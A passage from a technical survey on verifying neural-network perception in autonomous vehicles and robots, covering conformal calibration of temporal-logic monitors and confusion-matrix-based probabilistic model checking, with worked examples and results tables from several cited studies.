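With 19 drives, k is 0.9 × 20 = 18, so the limit is the 18th smallest score. If that score is 0.65, the threshold on "ped" becomes 0.35.

The calculation uses n + 1 because the next drive will also have a nonconformity score, making 20 in total. If the new score is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 20, it has an 18 in 20 chance of being among the 18 smallest. If it is, it does not exceed the limit, and the network detects every pedestrian frame in the drive. With only eight drives, k would be 9, but there is no ninth score, so the limit is infinite and "ped" has to be true in every frame. A 90% guarantee needs at least nine drives, and a 99% guarantee needs at least 99.

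Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, stress that the guarantee holds for any network, however bad. The threshold for a bad network is useless, though. If the network's scores were random noise, for example, the threshold on "ped" would have to be so low that nearly every frame counted as containing a pedestrian.

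They mostly calibrate on single images, and their method returns a set of plausible labels for each new image. For "ped", the set can contain "yes", "no" or both, and returning both is a principled way to report "unknown". But a 90% guarantee over all frames could be useless. Only 60 of the 600 frames in the car's drive contain a pedestrian, so a network that always outputs "no" is right on 90% of the frames. The procedure above avoids this because it scores only frames with a pedestrian.

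### Exchangeability

The ranks are equally likely only if the calibration drives and the new drive are exchangeable. *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) defines cases as exchangeable if shuffling them leaves their joint distribution unchanged. Drives picked independently from the same mix of roads, weather and traffic are exchangeable. Frames within one drive generally aren't, because neighbouring frames resemble each other, so 600 frames from one drive can't replace 600 drives.

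New weather breaks the condition. If all the calibration drives took place in summer, the limit isn't guaranteed to hold in snow. A change in driving policy also breaks it, for example if a software update makes the car pass closer to pedestrians, so that the camera sees them from new angles. Retraining the network on the calibration drives breaks it too, because the network will then do better on those drives than on new ones. In each case the procedure still returns a limit, without any warning that the guarantee no longer holds.

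Even when the condition holds, the 90% is an average over all the calibration sets the engineer might have collected. For any one set, the probability that the limit covers a new drive follows a Beta distribution, and *Conformal inference for cell type annotation with graph-structured constraints* (2024) gives the formula. With 19 drives in the set, this probability has a 42% chance of being below 90% and an 8% chance of being below 80%. With 1,000 drives, it is between 88% and 92% about 96% of the time.

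*Reliable Statistical Guarantees for Conformal Predictors with Small Datasets* (Sánchez-Domínguez, Lacasa and colleagues, 2025) proposes replacing a guarantee that holds on average with one about the single limit the engineer will use. The number of drives this requires can be calculated from the Beta distribution. An engineer who collects 29 drives and sets the limit at the largest score can be 95% confident that it covers at least 90% of future drives.

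### Embedding Temporal Logic

Kapoor and colleagues use this procedure in Embedding Temporal Logic (ETL), the logic behind their gripper example. An ETL predicate uses a pretrained encoder to measure how far the current image is from a reference image, or from the closest of several. A larger threshold makes an ETL predicate true more often, whereas it makes "ped" true less often.

They compare two ways to set the threshold. One tries every distance in the calibration data and keeps the one with the highest F1, which is

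2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

where TP, FP and FN are the numbers of correct detections, false positives and misses. Suppose a calibration run has seven frames. The predicate is really true in three of them, at distances of 0.20, 0.25 and 0.41, and false in the other four, at 0.33, 0.38, 0.40 and 0.60.

| Threshold | Correct detections | False positives | Misses | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.80 |
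| 0.41 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0.67 |

The F1-optimal threshold is 0.25, which accepts one miss to avoid three false positives.

The conformal threshold instead depends on the true frame (one in which the predicate is true) that is hardest to detect. The score for this run is 0.41, because any smaller threshold would miss that frame. Kapoor and colleagues compute one such score per run and take the k-th smallest as the threshold. They prove that, if the runs are exchangeable, the predicate then detects every true frame in a new run with probability at least 1 − α. Each run contributes only one score, so the guarantee holds however the errors are grouped within a run.

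Their simulated driving task uses a Dubins car, a vehicle that moves at constant speed and can only steer. They used 40 of their 100 runs for calibration and the other 60 for testing, and set α to 0.1.

| Predicate | Threshold | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car has reached goal A | F1-optimal | 0.87 | 0.83 |
| Car has reached goal A | conformal | 0.79 | 0.93 |
| Car is near obstacle C | F1-optimal | 0.69 | 0.94 |
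| Car is near obstacle C | conformal | 0.70 | 0.92 |

For the goal, the conformal threshold raised recall from 0.83 to 0.93, as intended, and lowered precision from 0.87 to 0.79. For the obstacle, it slightly lowered recall. In simulated pick-and-place tasks from the MetaWorld benchmark, it lowered recall from 0.999 to 0.883 for "grasped" and from 1.000 to 0.916 for "placed". Recall can fall because the procedure is designed to keep a fixed share of runs free of misses, and the F1-optimal threshold may already exceed that share. An engineer who wants high recall can use the larger of the two thresholds. This preserves the guarantee, since raising the threshold never causes a miss, but it may reduce precision.

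The theorem concerns the share of runs in which the predicate detected every true frame. These figures give the share of true frames it detected, so they don't test the theorem directly.

The manipulation experiments also included two tasks in which a robot arm stacks or sorts coloured blocks. Kapoor and colleagues compared ETL with PCA-kmeans and logpZO, two methods that measure how unusual an observation is instead of comparing it with a chosen reference image. The table gives F1 scores.

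| Task | ETL, F1-optimal | ETL, conformal | PCA-kmeans | logpZO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacking | 0.897 | 0.887 | 0.852 | 0.844 |
| Sorting | 0.593 | 0.556 | 0.585 | 0.534 |
| Pick-and-place | 0.961 | 0.923 | 0.815 | 0.992 |
| Average | 0.817 | 0.789 | 0.751 | 0.790 |

ETL's advantage is small, and with the conformal threshold its average is no better than logpZO's. All the methods did badly on sorting. ETL got the order of grasping and placing right in all 24 pick-and-place runs.

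The last experiments used DROID, a collection of recordings of real robots. On five episodes with two to four phases each, ETL had a mean F1 of 0.813, compared with 0.390 for the vision-language model Qwen2-VL. But Qwen2-VL dates from 2024 and the model tested has only 2 billion parameters, so the gap is weak evidence about current models. ETL also had the advantage of an encoder trained on DROID. The vision-language model still did better on the only episode with four phases (0.585 compared with 0.531).

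A further test used 25 DROID episodes in which a robot grasps something and then releases it, 10 for calibration and 15 for evaluation. The "release" predicate had recall of 1.000 but precision of only 0.162, because an open gripper looks much the same before a grasp as after a release. It agreed with ground truth in 16.3% of frames, which implies it was marked true in almost every frame. Kapoor and colleagues report that the monitor still identified the correct order in every episode. This is weak evidence, because every episode contained a grasp followed by a release, and a monitor that always returned "yes" would have had the same result.

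### From one predicate to a formula

A recall guarantee for a predicate is useful only where a missed detection could cause the monitor to overlook a violation. In the car's rule, "ped" has negative polarity and the wheel sensor is exact, so the monitor can overlook a violation only if the network misses a pedestrian frame. A 90% guarantee that the network detects every pedestrian frame in a drive therefore limits the chance of overlooking a violation in that drive to 10%. It doesn't limit false alarms.

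For "eventually A", the same guarantee protects against missed arrivals, which are less dangerous than false ones. The monitor will probably detect when the car reaches the goal, but it may also report an arrival that never happened. The higher recall for goal A on the Dubins car came with lower precision, which made false arrivals more likely.

When a formula contains several learned predicates, their failure rates can add up. If two predicates each miss something in 10% of runs, as many as 20% of runs may contain a miss. Calibrating each predicate to a 5% miss rate brings that maximum back to 10% but produces more false positives.

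The 10% is also a share of all drives, not just those with a violation. If only 2% of drives contain a violation, a monitor could miss them all and stay well within the 10% limit. To limit missed violations, an engineer has to calibrate on drives that contain violations, which may be hard to collect.

### Bounding a formula's robustness

An engineer can calibrate the formula's robustness instead of calibrating each predicate. *Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification* (Lindemann, Qin and colleagues, 2022) does this for monitors that predict whether a system is about to violate a signal temporal logic rule. The monitors have exact past states and use a recurrent neural network to predict future ones. The same calculation works if the error comes from classifying images.

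Their direct method gives each calibration run the score

estimated robustness − true robustness

which is positive when the estimate is too optimistic. With C as the k-th smallest score, the true robustness of a new run is at least the estimate minus C, with probability 1 − α. If the estimated robustness of F[0,10] slow is 5 km/h and C is 3 km/h, the monitor can certify a robustness of 2 km/h, and the rule passes. If C is 6 km/h, the lower bound is negative, and the monitor can't certify the rule.

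Lindemann and colleagues tested this on a simulated F-16 that had to stay above a minimum altitude for the next 200 time steps, or two seconds. With a target of 95%, the bound held in 96 of 100 test runs. They also tested two lane-keeping controllers in the driving simulator CARLA, each with two rules. The bound held in 92 to 98 of 100 runs. That spread around 95% is about what chance would produce with 200 calibration runs.

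Lindemann and colleagues' indirect method bounds the error in every predicted state, then computes the worst robustness those bounds allow. This shows which predicate might fail and when, whereas the direct method gives only a single figure for the whole specification. But the indirect method divides the allowed failure rate by the number of time steps. For the F-16, 5% divided by 200 leaves 0.025% per step, which requires at least 3,999 calibration runs. They had 5,680 runs, which was just enough, but the bound at each step had to be the largest error in the calibration data. They could not use this method in CARLA, where they had only 200 runs.

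*Robust Conformal Prediction for STL Runtime Verification under Distribution Shift* (Zhao, Hoxha and colleagues, 2023) avoids splitting the 5% across steps. It divides each step's error by the typical error size for that step, then uses the largest result as the run's only score. A limit on that score limits the error at every step at once.

In the indirect method, a lower bound on the margin of p gives only an upper bound on the margin of "not p", so both groups first rewrite the formula without negations. The car's rule becomes "at every frame, there is no pedestrian in view or the car is slow within a second", and "no pedestrian in view" gets its own lower bound.

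### Why errors do not grow inside the formula

Hoxha and colleagues wanted a monitor that works from images and can certify new formulas without retraining. They start with a fixed list of "atoms", such as "the way ahead was clear throughout the last four steps", and allow any formula that combines them with "and" and "or". All their formulas are about the past, so the monitor never has to predict the future.

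Their method relies on the fact that minimum and maximum never enlarge an error. Let a₁, …, aₘ be the true robustness values of the atoms, and let â₁, …, âₘ be estimates that are each within q of the true value. If aⱼ is the smallest true value, then

min(â₁, …, âₘ) ≤ âⱼ ≤ aⱼ + q = min(a₁, …, aₘ) + q

Swapping the estimates and the true values gives the same inequality in the other direction, so the two minimums differ by at most q. A similar argument works for the maximum. Since "and" takes a minimum and "or" a maximum, the formula's estimated robustness is also within q of its true value, however deeply the operators are nested. Mathematicians call functions with this property 1-Lipschitz.

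Minimum and maximum are also monotone, so lowering an input never raises the result. The monitor therefore only needs to guard against overestimates to get a lower bound on the formula's robustness. Suppose it estimates the robustness of two atoms at 1.2 and 0.7 metres, and q is 0.5 metres. Their conjunction has an estimated robustness of 0.7 metres and a certified lower bound of 0.2 metres, so the monitor reports "safe". If q were 0.8 metres, the lower bound would be −0.1 metres and the monitor would report "uncertain".

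The argument requires all the estimates to be within q at the same time, so Hoxha and colleagues score each calibration run by the largest scaled overestimate of any atom. One calibration is then valid for every formula built from these atoms, without dividing α among the atoms.

The method also needs a true numerical value for every atom in the calibration data. Atoms about distance, speed or clearance have one, but "a pedestrian is in view" is only true or false. To certify the car's rule this way, an engineer would have to replace "ped" with something measurable, such as "the nearest pedestrian is less than 20 metres away". Otherwise, the engineer could use a recall guarantee.

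### Calibrating before or after aggregation

Hoxha and colleagues built two monitors with the same kind of image encoder. The rolling monitor estimates seven current values, such as the clearance ahead and the speed margin. It stores these values and uses them to evaluate "always" and "eventually" over the recent past. The semantic-basis monitor directly estimates the robustness of 70 atoms, which apply "always" or "eventually" to each of the seven predicates over five time windows.

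The rolling monitor has an easier learning task than the semantic-basis monitor. It can also evaluate any past-time formula over its seven predicates within the stored history of 17 time steps, while the semantic-basis monitor can evaluate only combinations of its atoms. Hoxha and colleagues prove that any set of values that supports all these combinations must be at least as informative as the atoms' values, since each atom is itself one of the combinations.

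The monitors also calibrate at different stages. The rolling monitor calibrates the individual estimates before aggregating them over time, so its limit has to cover the worst error at any step in the window. The semantic-basis monitor calibrates the aggregated value. Suppose the true clearances over three steps are 5, 1 and 5 metres, and the estimates are 8, 1.2 and 5. The smallest clearance is off by only 0.2 metres, but calibration before aggregation still has to allow for the 3-metre error at the first step, which doesn't affect the minimum.

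The first experiment simulates a robot crossing a road among three pedestrians, with small overhead images degraded by fog, compression and noise. The second uses recorded traffic from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, which Hoxha and colleagues rendered as bird's-eye images. The traffic is therefore realistic, but the experiment does not test whether the network can find pedestrians in camera images.

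The table gives the limit q for "the way ahead was clear throughout the last K steps", with a target of 90%. The percentages are the share of time steps that the monitor certified as safe. The rule held at nearly every step, so any shortfall from 100% is due to the monitor being conservative.

| K | Crossroad, rolling | Crossroad, semantic basis | Waymo, rolling | Waymo, semantic basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
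| 1 | 0.21 (98.6%) | 0.33 (98.9%) | 0.91 (98.1%) | 0.81 (98.1%) |
| 4 | 0.38 (95.8%) | 0.39 (96.7%) | 1.64 (91.0%) | 0.82 (96.9%) |
| 16 | 2.25 (60.0%) | 0.56 (87.4%) | 2.94 (74.4%) | 1.91 (85.5%) |

On the crossroad, the rolling monitor has the tighter limit up to about three steps, but at 16 steps the semantic-basis monitor's limit is four times tighter. On Waymo, the semantic-basis monitor is tighter throughout. Both do much better than a monitor that divides α among all the predicates and time steps in the formula. At K = 16 on the crossroad, that monitor has a limit of 6.68 and certifies only 36.2% of steps.

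Hoxha and colleagues got these figures by recalibrating for each formula with stored errors. Recalibrating takes little work, but a single bound that covers every formula at once would be looser. The guarantee behind the figures also applies only to one randomly chosen moment in each run, so in a Waymo recording of 88 steps, such a bound may fail at about nine steps on average and still meet its target.

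A stronger version of the guarantee holds at every step of a run at once, because it scores each calibration run by its worst moment. It also makes the monitor much less useful. For K = 16 on the crossroad, the share of steps that the semantic-basis monitor certified fell from 87.4% to 36.5%. Hoxha and colleagues write that the rolling monitor is better on both benchmarks under this guarantee, but in their results its limit is tighter only on Waymo. On the crossroad, the semantic-basis monitor's limit was tighter for every formula they tested.

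The Waymo results also show that a monitor can meet a 90% target and still certify many violations as safe. One safety rule held at 96% of steps. The semantic-basis monitor certified 85% of all steps as safe, and 98.5% of these certificates were correct. But it also certified 31.9% of the steps that violated the rule, while the rolling monitor certified 10.4% of them. Under the stronger guarantee, neither monitor certified any violation, but the semantic-basis monitor certified only 52% of all steps and the rolling monitor 46%.

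Hoxha and colleagues report no false certificates for a lane-change rule that requires clear space in front and on both sides. The rule held at almost every step, so there were very few violations for the monitors to miss.

### Allowing for changed conditions

If conditions after deployment differ from those during calibration, keeping a monitor's guarantee requires assuming a limit on the difference. Zhao and colleagues measure the difference in several ways. The simplest is total variation distance, the largest amount by which the probability of any event differs between the two sets of conditions.

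Suppose all the calibration drives took place on clear roads, and 4% of the drives after deployment will be in snow. The total variation distance is then at most 4%. To keep the overall failure rate within 10%, the engineer calibrates for a 6% failure rate. The total then stays within 10% even if the monitor fails on every snowy drive, so the guarantee doesn't limit the failure rate on snowy drives alone. If snow might affect 10% of drives or more, failures in snow could account for the full 10%, and the method returns no finite limit.

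Zhao and colleagues demonstrated the effect on F-16 altitude data by increasing the random noise after calibration. Their target was 80%, and the distance between the two distributions of scores was at most 0.142. The ordinary direct method fell short, but the adjusted method, which in effect calibrated for about 94%, reached the target. The indirect methods reached 80% even without the adjustment, but only because they were more conservative than necessary.

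*Distributionally Robust Predictive Runtime Verification under Spatio-Temporal Logic Specifications* (Zhao, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) extended the approach to groups of drones, where the change might be one drone deliberately ignoring the common control strategy. The logic it uses can also express requirements about how the drones are positioned and connected.

Small physical changes can use up much of the allowance. In a simulated robot-arm experiment, a box could start anywhere in a 20-centimetre square, and Zhao and colleagues shifted that square by one centimetre along each axis. The old and new squares overlap by about 90%, so the total variation distance between the starting positions is nearly 10%. The distance that matters is between the monitor's errors in the two settings. It can be much smaller, but estimating it requires runs with ground truth from the new conditions. Zhao and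 colleagues sampled 800 runs from each setting to estimate it. An engineer with that many labelled runs from the new conditions could recalibrate on them instead.

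## Estimating how often the whole system will violate the specification

A monitor does not affect the drive it evaluates, but when the classifier feeds the controller, a missed pedestrian can mean that the car never brakes. Here the formula refers to the true state of the world, and the engineer wants to know how often misclassification will cause the system to violate it. Test drives can measure this, but rare violations require a great many drives, and each new controller needs a new set. Several research groups instead calculate the probability of a violation from the classifier's confusion matrix.

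### From a confusion matrix to a Markov chain

*Leveraging Classification Metrics for Quantitative System-Level Analysis with Temporal Logic Specifications* (Badithela, Wongpiromsarn and Murray, 2021) introduces the basic construction. In its example, a car drives along a road divided into cells, towards a stretch of sidewalk that holds a pedestrian, some other object or nothing. The true class stays the same as the car approaches. At each time step the classifier outputs one of the three classes, and the controller acts as if the output were correct.

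For a fixed true class x, the confusion matrix gives the probability C(y | x) of each report y, and the controller determines the car's next state after each report. The probability of moving from state s to state s′ is therefore

P(s, s′) = the sum of C(y | x) over all reports y that make the controller move the car from s to s′

These probabilities define a Markov chain over the car's positions and speeds, and the model checker Storm computes the probability that the car satisfies a formula. Each true class needs its own chain. An engineer who knows how common the classes are can average the results.

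Badithela and colleagues use this confusion matrix in their main example:

| True class | Reported as pedestrian | Reported as object | Reported as empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | 10/15 | 2/15 | 3/15 |
| Object | 2/15 | 11/15 | 2/15 |
| Empty | 3/15 | 2/15 | 10/15 |

The specification has three formulas. Let "reached" mean that the car is in or beyond the last cell before the sidewalk, "stopped" that it is stationary in that cell, and "early" that it is stationary in an earlier one.

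G((ped and reached) implies stopped)

G(not ped implies not stopped)

G(not early)

The third formula as printed in the paper also forbids stopping in the last cell, which contradicts the first formula. The version here follows the English description.

A shorter road makes the calculation simple enough to do by hand. The car starts in cell 1 at a speed of one cell per step, has a maximum speed of two, and must stop in cell 5 for a pedestrian. At each step it advances by its current speed and then adjusts that speed. A report of "empty" raises the speed to two. A report of "object" or "pedestrian" sets it to one, except that a report of "pedestrian" when the car is in cell 4 at speed one makes it stop in cell 5. The run ends when the car reaches or passes cell 5.

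If there is a pedestrian, each report keeps the car slow with probability 12/15 = 0.8 and speeds it up with probability 0.2. To stop, the car must arrive in cell 4 at speed one. It can get there through three slow steps, with probability 0.8³ = 0.512, or by speeding up at the first step and slowing down at the second, with probability 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16. The next report must be "pedestrian", which has probability 10/15, so the probability of stopping is (0.512 + 0.16) × 10/15 = 0.448.

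| True class | What the car must do | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| Pedestrian | stop in cell 5 | 0.448 |
| Object | not stop in cell 5 | 0.898 |
| Empty | not stop in cell 5 | 0.948 |

The third formula always holds, because the controller never stops the car early. If 10% of approaches have a pedestrian, 20% an object and 70% neither, the car violates the specification in about 11% of approaches. Half of these violations occur in approaches with a pedestrian.

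The classifier recognises a pedestrian in two-thirds of images, but the car stops for fewer than half of pedestrians. The effect of an error depends on when it happens. Mistaking a pedestrian for an object is harmless until cell 4, where it makes the car drive on. A report of "empty" at the first step even makes the car more likely to stop, because the car then goes faster and needs fewer suitable reports afterwards.

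The same classifier can give very different success rates depending on the car's speed. Badithela and colleagues used a road of 65 cells, with the stopping place in cell 56 and speeds of up to 10. A car that starts at speed 10 can stop in time only if it slows down at every step. This requires nine reports of "pedestrian" or "object" followed by one of "pedestrian", which has a probability of (12/15)⁹ × 10/15, or about 0.0895 (misprinted as 0.895 in an earlier version of the paper). If the maximum speed is one, only the last report matters, and the probability is 0.67.

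### Why the highest recall is not always best

Developers of safety-critical systems often favour recall over precision. Badithela and colleagues tested this preference by varying recall and precision for a car with a maximum speed of five. With higher recall and lower precision, the car was more likely to stop for a pedestrian, but also more likely to stop when there was none. No setting was best for all the formulas.

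The short road shows how large the trade-off is. For the next table, the confusion matrix is derived from precision and recall by their method, which defines precision as if the three classes were equally common. The last column uses the 10%, 20% and 70% mix.

| Recall | Precision | Stops for a pedestrian | Passes an object | Passes an empty sidewalk | Approaches with a violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
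| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.97 | 0.99 | 6% |
| 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 9% |
| 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.61 | 0.79 | 23% |

If all violations count equally, the highest recall is the worst of the three choices. It becomes the best only if failing to stop for a pedestrian is more than about nine times as bad as stopping needlessly. The formulas don't weight the violations, so the engineer has to choose weights before choosing a threshold.

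### An aircraft on a taxiway

*Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues, 2023) applied the same idea to a real network, Boeing's experimental TaxiNet. TaxiNet takes a camera image from a taxiing aircraft and estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line and its heading relative to that line. A controller uses the two estimates to steer. The aircraft must never be more than 8 metres from the centre line or turned more than 35 degrees away from it.

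TaxiNet has 24 layers, and nobody has a mathematical model of every image its camera could produce. Păsăreanu and colleagues therefore replaced the camera and network with a table of probabilities. They divided distances into five classes and headings into three, then estimated the probabilities by counting the network's outputs on 11,108 test images. The size of the resulting model depends on the number of classes, not on the size of the network.

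| True heading | Read as straight | Read as left | Read as right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight (7,035 images) | 67.5% | 30.4% | 2.1% |
| Left (2,101 images) | 4.3% | 95.7% | 0% |
| Right (1,972 images) | 37.7% | 10.7% | 51.6% |

In the published model, these errors can lead to a violation within two steps. Suppose the aircraft is on the centre line and pointing straight ahead. The network often reads this heading as "left", and the controller corrects by turning right. With less common misreadings included, the chance of a right turn is about 27%. That turn leaves the aircraft right of the line and pointing right. At the next step, there is a 3.7% chance that the network's estimates make the controller turn right again, which takes the aircraft past the heading limit. The probability of this violation is therefore about 1%. Within three steps, the probability of breaking either limit is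 about 2.6%.

Păsăreanu and colleagues also tested a check that rejects images on which the network is likely to be wrong. They derived the check's rules from the activity of the network's inner neurons on a separate set of images. About 82% of the test images passed, and heading accuracy on those was 76%, compared with 70% on the full set. When an image fails, the system takes another, and after ten failures in a row it aborts. The check lowered the calculated probability of a violation.

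The model gives a very low probability of aborting because it treats each new image as an independent attempt. With a failure rate of 17.9%, the chance of ten failures in a row is about 3 in 100 million. If failures come from poor light, the nine images after a first failure will probably fail too, and aborts will be much more common than the model predicts.

### Separate models for bright and dark images

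The 11,108 images mix different lighting conditions. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (Watson, Alur and colleagues, 2025) separates them by lighting and reports that TaxiNet's heading accuracy was 91.25% on bright images but 53.87% on dark ones. A single confusion matrix for all the images hides this difference. It also implies that the lighting changes at random from one step to the next, so long dark stretches almost never occur in the model.

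They therefore built one Markov chain for each condition. A "scenario" is a condition that lasts a fixed number of steps, such as 20 steps in bright light. For each starting state, a scenario summary records the probability of a violation and the probability of ending in each safe state. Once a violation occurs, the model stays in an error state, so the violation probability includes violations at any step of the scenario.

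A two-state example from the paper shows how summaries combine. From state 1, a scenario ends in state 1 with probability 0.6, in state 2 with probability 0.2 and in an error with probability 0.2. From state 2, the corresponding probabilities are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.1. If the system starts in state 1 and runs the scenario twice, the probability of an error is

0.2 + 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.34

The first term covers an error in the first run, and the other two cover an error in the second. Let A be the matrix of probabilities of ending in each safe state, and b the vector of error probabilities. Running scenario 1 and then scenario 2 gives the summary (A₁A₂, b₁ + A₁b₂). The model checker has to analyse each scenario only once, and any sequence of scenarios then needs only matrix multiplication.

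Watson and colleagues applied this method to TaxiNet and to F1Tenth, a small autonomous racing car. In their idealised F1Tenth simulation, a network estimates the car's state from lidar readings as the car drives through left turns, right turns and straights. An error means hitting the edge of the track or taking more than 30 steps over a segment. The table gives the highest error probability over all starting distributions in which the aircraft or car has at least a 90% chance of being centred and pointing straight ahead.

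| System | Sequence of scenarios | Error probability |
|---|---|---|
| TaxiNet | bright, bright | 0.030 |
| TaxiNet | bright, dark | 0.323 |
| TaxiNet | dark, bright | 0.368 |
| TaxiNet | dark, dark | 0.551 |
| TaxiNet | all images pooled, twice | 0.307 |
| F1Tenth | four straights | 0 |
| F1Tenth | four right turns | 0.069 |
| F1Tenth | four left turns | 0.338 |
| F1Tenth | right, straight, straight, left | 0.514 |

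The pooled estimate is ten times too high for an aircraft that taxis only in bright light, and just over half the correct figure for one that taxis only in the dark. The order of scenarios also affects the risk, because each scenario starts from the states in which the previous one ended. A single left turn after two straights is riskier than four left turns in a row, so adding up separate figures for a track's segments would not give a reliable estimate of its risk.

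### A bound for any order of scenarios

An engineer may not know in advance when clouds will darken the taxiway. Watson and colleagues therefore provide a rule that bounds the error probability for every possible order. It requires a condition on the starting distribution with two properties:

- From any start that meets the condition, each scenario leads to an error with probability at most ε.
- If no error occurs, the distribution at the end of the scenario meets the condition again.

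The same bound ε then applies to every later scenario, whatever came before it, so the error probability over k scenarios is at most

1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ

In the two-state example, the condition could be that neither state has a starting probability above 0.7. The highest error probability in one run is then 0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.17. Watson and colleagues give 0.15, which is too low. After a run without an error, neither state has a probability above 0.64, so the condition still holds. For two runs, the rule gives a bound of 0.311, and the exact worst case is 0.301.

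The rule was much less informative in the case studies. For TaxiNet with any mixture of bright and dark scenarios, Watson and colleagues found ε = 0.306, which gives a bound of 52% for two scenarios and 97% for ten. For F1Tenth with all three types of segment, ε was 0.74. Leaving out left turns lowered it to 0.13, but the bound for four segments was still 43%, whereas the exact error probability for four right turns was 7%. The rule worked best for straights, where it gave a bound of zero for any number of segments. Watson and colleagues warn that all these figures come from simplified models. The figures are more useful for comparing conditions than for predicting accident rates.

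### Which way the assumptions push the estimate

These calculations assume that the classifier's error at each step is independent of its earlier errors. Errors in neighbouring frames are often related, and how this affects the estimate depends on how many errors it takes to cause a violation. On the 65-cell road, one wrong report of "empty" prevents a car that starts at speed 10 from stopping in time. If the classifier gave the same report throughout each approach, the car would stop for 67% of pedestrians instead of 9%, so assuming independence would greatly overestimate violations.

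For the aircraft it does the opposite, because exceeding the heading limit takes at least two misreadings in a row. If the shadow that caused the first misreading always caused the second too, the probability of a violation within two steps could rise from 1% to about 26%. The confusion matrix doesn't show this, because its test images for right-turned aircraft need not resemble the images the classifier receives just after a misreading.

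The test images also have to match the conditions of use. The calculation will usually underestimate violations if conditions in deployment are darker or rainier than in the test images, and it will overestimate them if the test set contains mostly difficult images. Păsăreanu and colleagues state both assumptions and leave relaxing them to future work.

The finite model introduces another error because it treats all positions within a cell alike. A car at the near edge of a cell may detect an obstacle more reliably than one at the far edge, so using the cell's average can bias the estimated violation rate in either direction. The model also rounds the car's movement to whole cells. To be safe, engineers often have the model checker assume that the car moves to the worst cell it could reach next, which raises the estimate.

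Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, show how large this effect can be. They simulated a vehicle that drives to a waypoint on a 12-by-12 map with noisy estimates of the waypoint's position. They could guarantee only a 0.036 probability of success with square cells 1 unit wide, but 0.9998 with cells 0.5 units wide.

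Each entry in a confusion matrix is estimated from a limited number of images, and an entry of zero can only be too low. For example, TaxiNet never classified an aircraft on the far left of the taxiway as being to the right of the centre line, but it was tested on only 398 images of aircraft on the far left. A true error rate of up to about 0.75% is compatible with that result at 95% confidence. A system model that sets the error rate to zero excludes every violation that begins with this mistake.

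### Intervals instead of single probabilities

One way to account for sampling error is to replace each probability with a confidence interval. Suppose the pedestrian row of the matrix on the short road came from 150 images. The 95% intervals are then about 59% to 74% for a report of "pedestrian" and 14% to 27% for "empty". If the model checker may choose any values within these intervals at each step, the probability of stopping lies between about 0.33 and 0.57, rather than being exactly 0.448. Engineers call a model with such ranges an interval Markov model, or an interval Markov decision process if it also leaves some of the system's moves unspecified.

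Păsăreanu and colleagues computed confidence intervals for TaxiNet with a tool called FACT, which derives an algebraic expression for the violation probability. Within a two-hour limit, they could not analyse a time horizon longer than four, even after removing transitions that never occurred in the data. Without confidence intervals, the model checker handled a horizon of 30 in under 0.1 seconds.

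Cleaveland, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Conservative Perception Models for Probabilistic Verification*, use an interval Markov decision process to allow for both sampling error and differences within a cell. Their method has three steps:

1. Divide the distance to the obstacle into cells.
2. Compute a confidence interval for the detection rate in each cell. To be 95% confident in all the intervals at once, divide the 5% among the cells. With 40 cells, each interval needs 99.875% confidence.
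3. Fit a smooth curve for detection rate against distance, and widen each interval at both ends by the amount the curve changes within the cell.

The resulting range provably contains the true safety probability with the chosen confidence, provided the curve does not underestimate how much the detection rate varies within a cell.

They tested this on automatic emergency braking in CARLA, with YOLO11 as the detector. They estimated the detection rates from about 181,000 images taken on drives at a constant 6 metres per second. In a separate test, the car started 50 metres from a parked car at 20 metres per second, and 330 of 500 runs ended in a crash. The true crash probability was therefore between 62% and 70%, with 95% confidence. The full method's range contained this result for every cell width they tried. Without the third step, the range was correct only for small cells. A model with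 single estimated probabilities, like the one Badithela and colleagues use, never gave a correct range.

However, the range can become too wide to be useful, especially with large cells. Smaller cells have less internal variation but contain fewer images, so the confidence intervals grow. Using intervals also doesn't remove the assumption that errors are independent. If a detector that has just missed an obstacle will probably miss it again, the chance of a second miss may lie well outside an interval calculated from all the images.

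### Checking the model in new conditions

Confidence intervals apply to the conditions in which the engineer collected the images. Peper and colleagues add a check for use elsewhere. They build an interval model and compute the lowest success probability it allows. They then collect labelled runs in the new environment and use Bayesian statistics to estimate which error rates are plausible there. This gives, for each cell, the probability that the new error rates lie within the original intervals. If this probability is high, the original guarantee probably still applies.

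In the waypoint experiment, the vehicle had to come within 2 units of its target. It always succeeded in tests under the original conditions, although the interval model guaranteed a success probability of only 58%. Peper and colleagues then shifted the vehicle's estimates of the target's position.

| Shift | Success rate | Probability that the model still applies |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 0.65 to 0.78 |
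| 2.45 | 50.5% | 0 |
| 2.70 | 17.6% | 0 |
| 3.00 | 2.5% | 0 |

The check separated the two groups perfectly, but the task was easy because every shift in the test was larger than the 2-unit radius that counted as success. Peper and colleagues excluded smaller shifts because they could not clearly classify them as inside or outside the model. An engineer would most need the check for these smaller shifts.

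The figures in the last column are also medians over all cells. Peper and colleagues chose the median because cells with little data would otherwise dominate the result. But a median can stay high when the model is wrong in almost half the cells, and those may include the few in which a misreading causes a crash. Peper and colleagues base their formal guarantee on the most conservative version of the check, which uses the lowest probability in any cell. An engineer who relies on the median should inspect the cells near the obstacle separately, and collect more labelled images there if the data are too sparse to decide.

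## Proving a property that contains a network

Proving a property means showing that no input violates it, so a low violation probability is not enough. Testing can't show this, because there are about 10⁶¹⁶ possible grey images of only 16 by 16 pixels. But a trained network is fixed arithmetic, so a solver can reason about all its inputs at once. A specification network is also arithmetic and can be part of the same proof.

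### The stop-sign rule as a query

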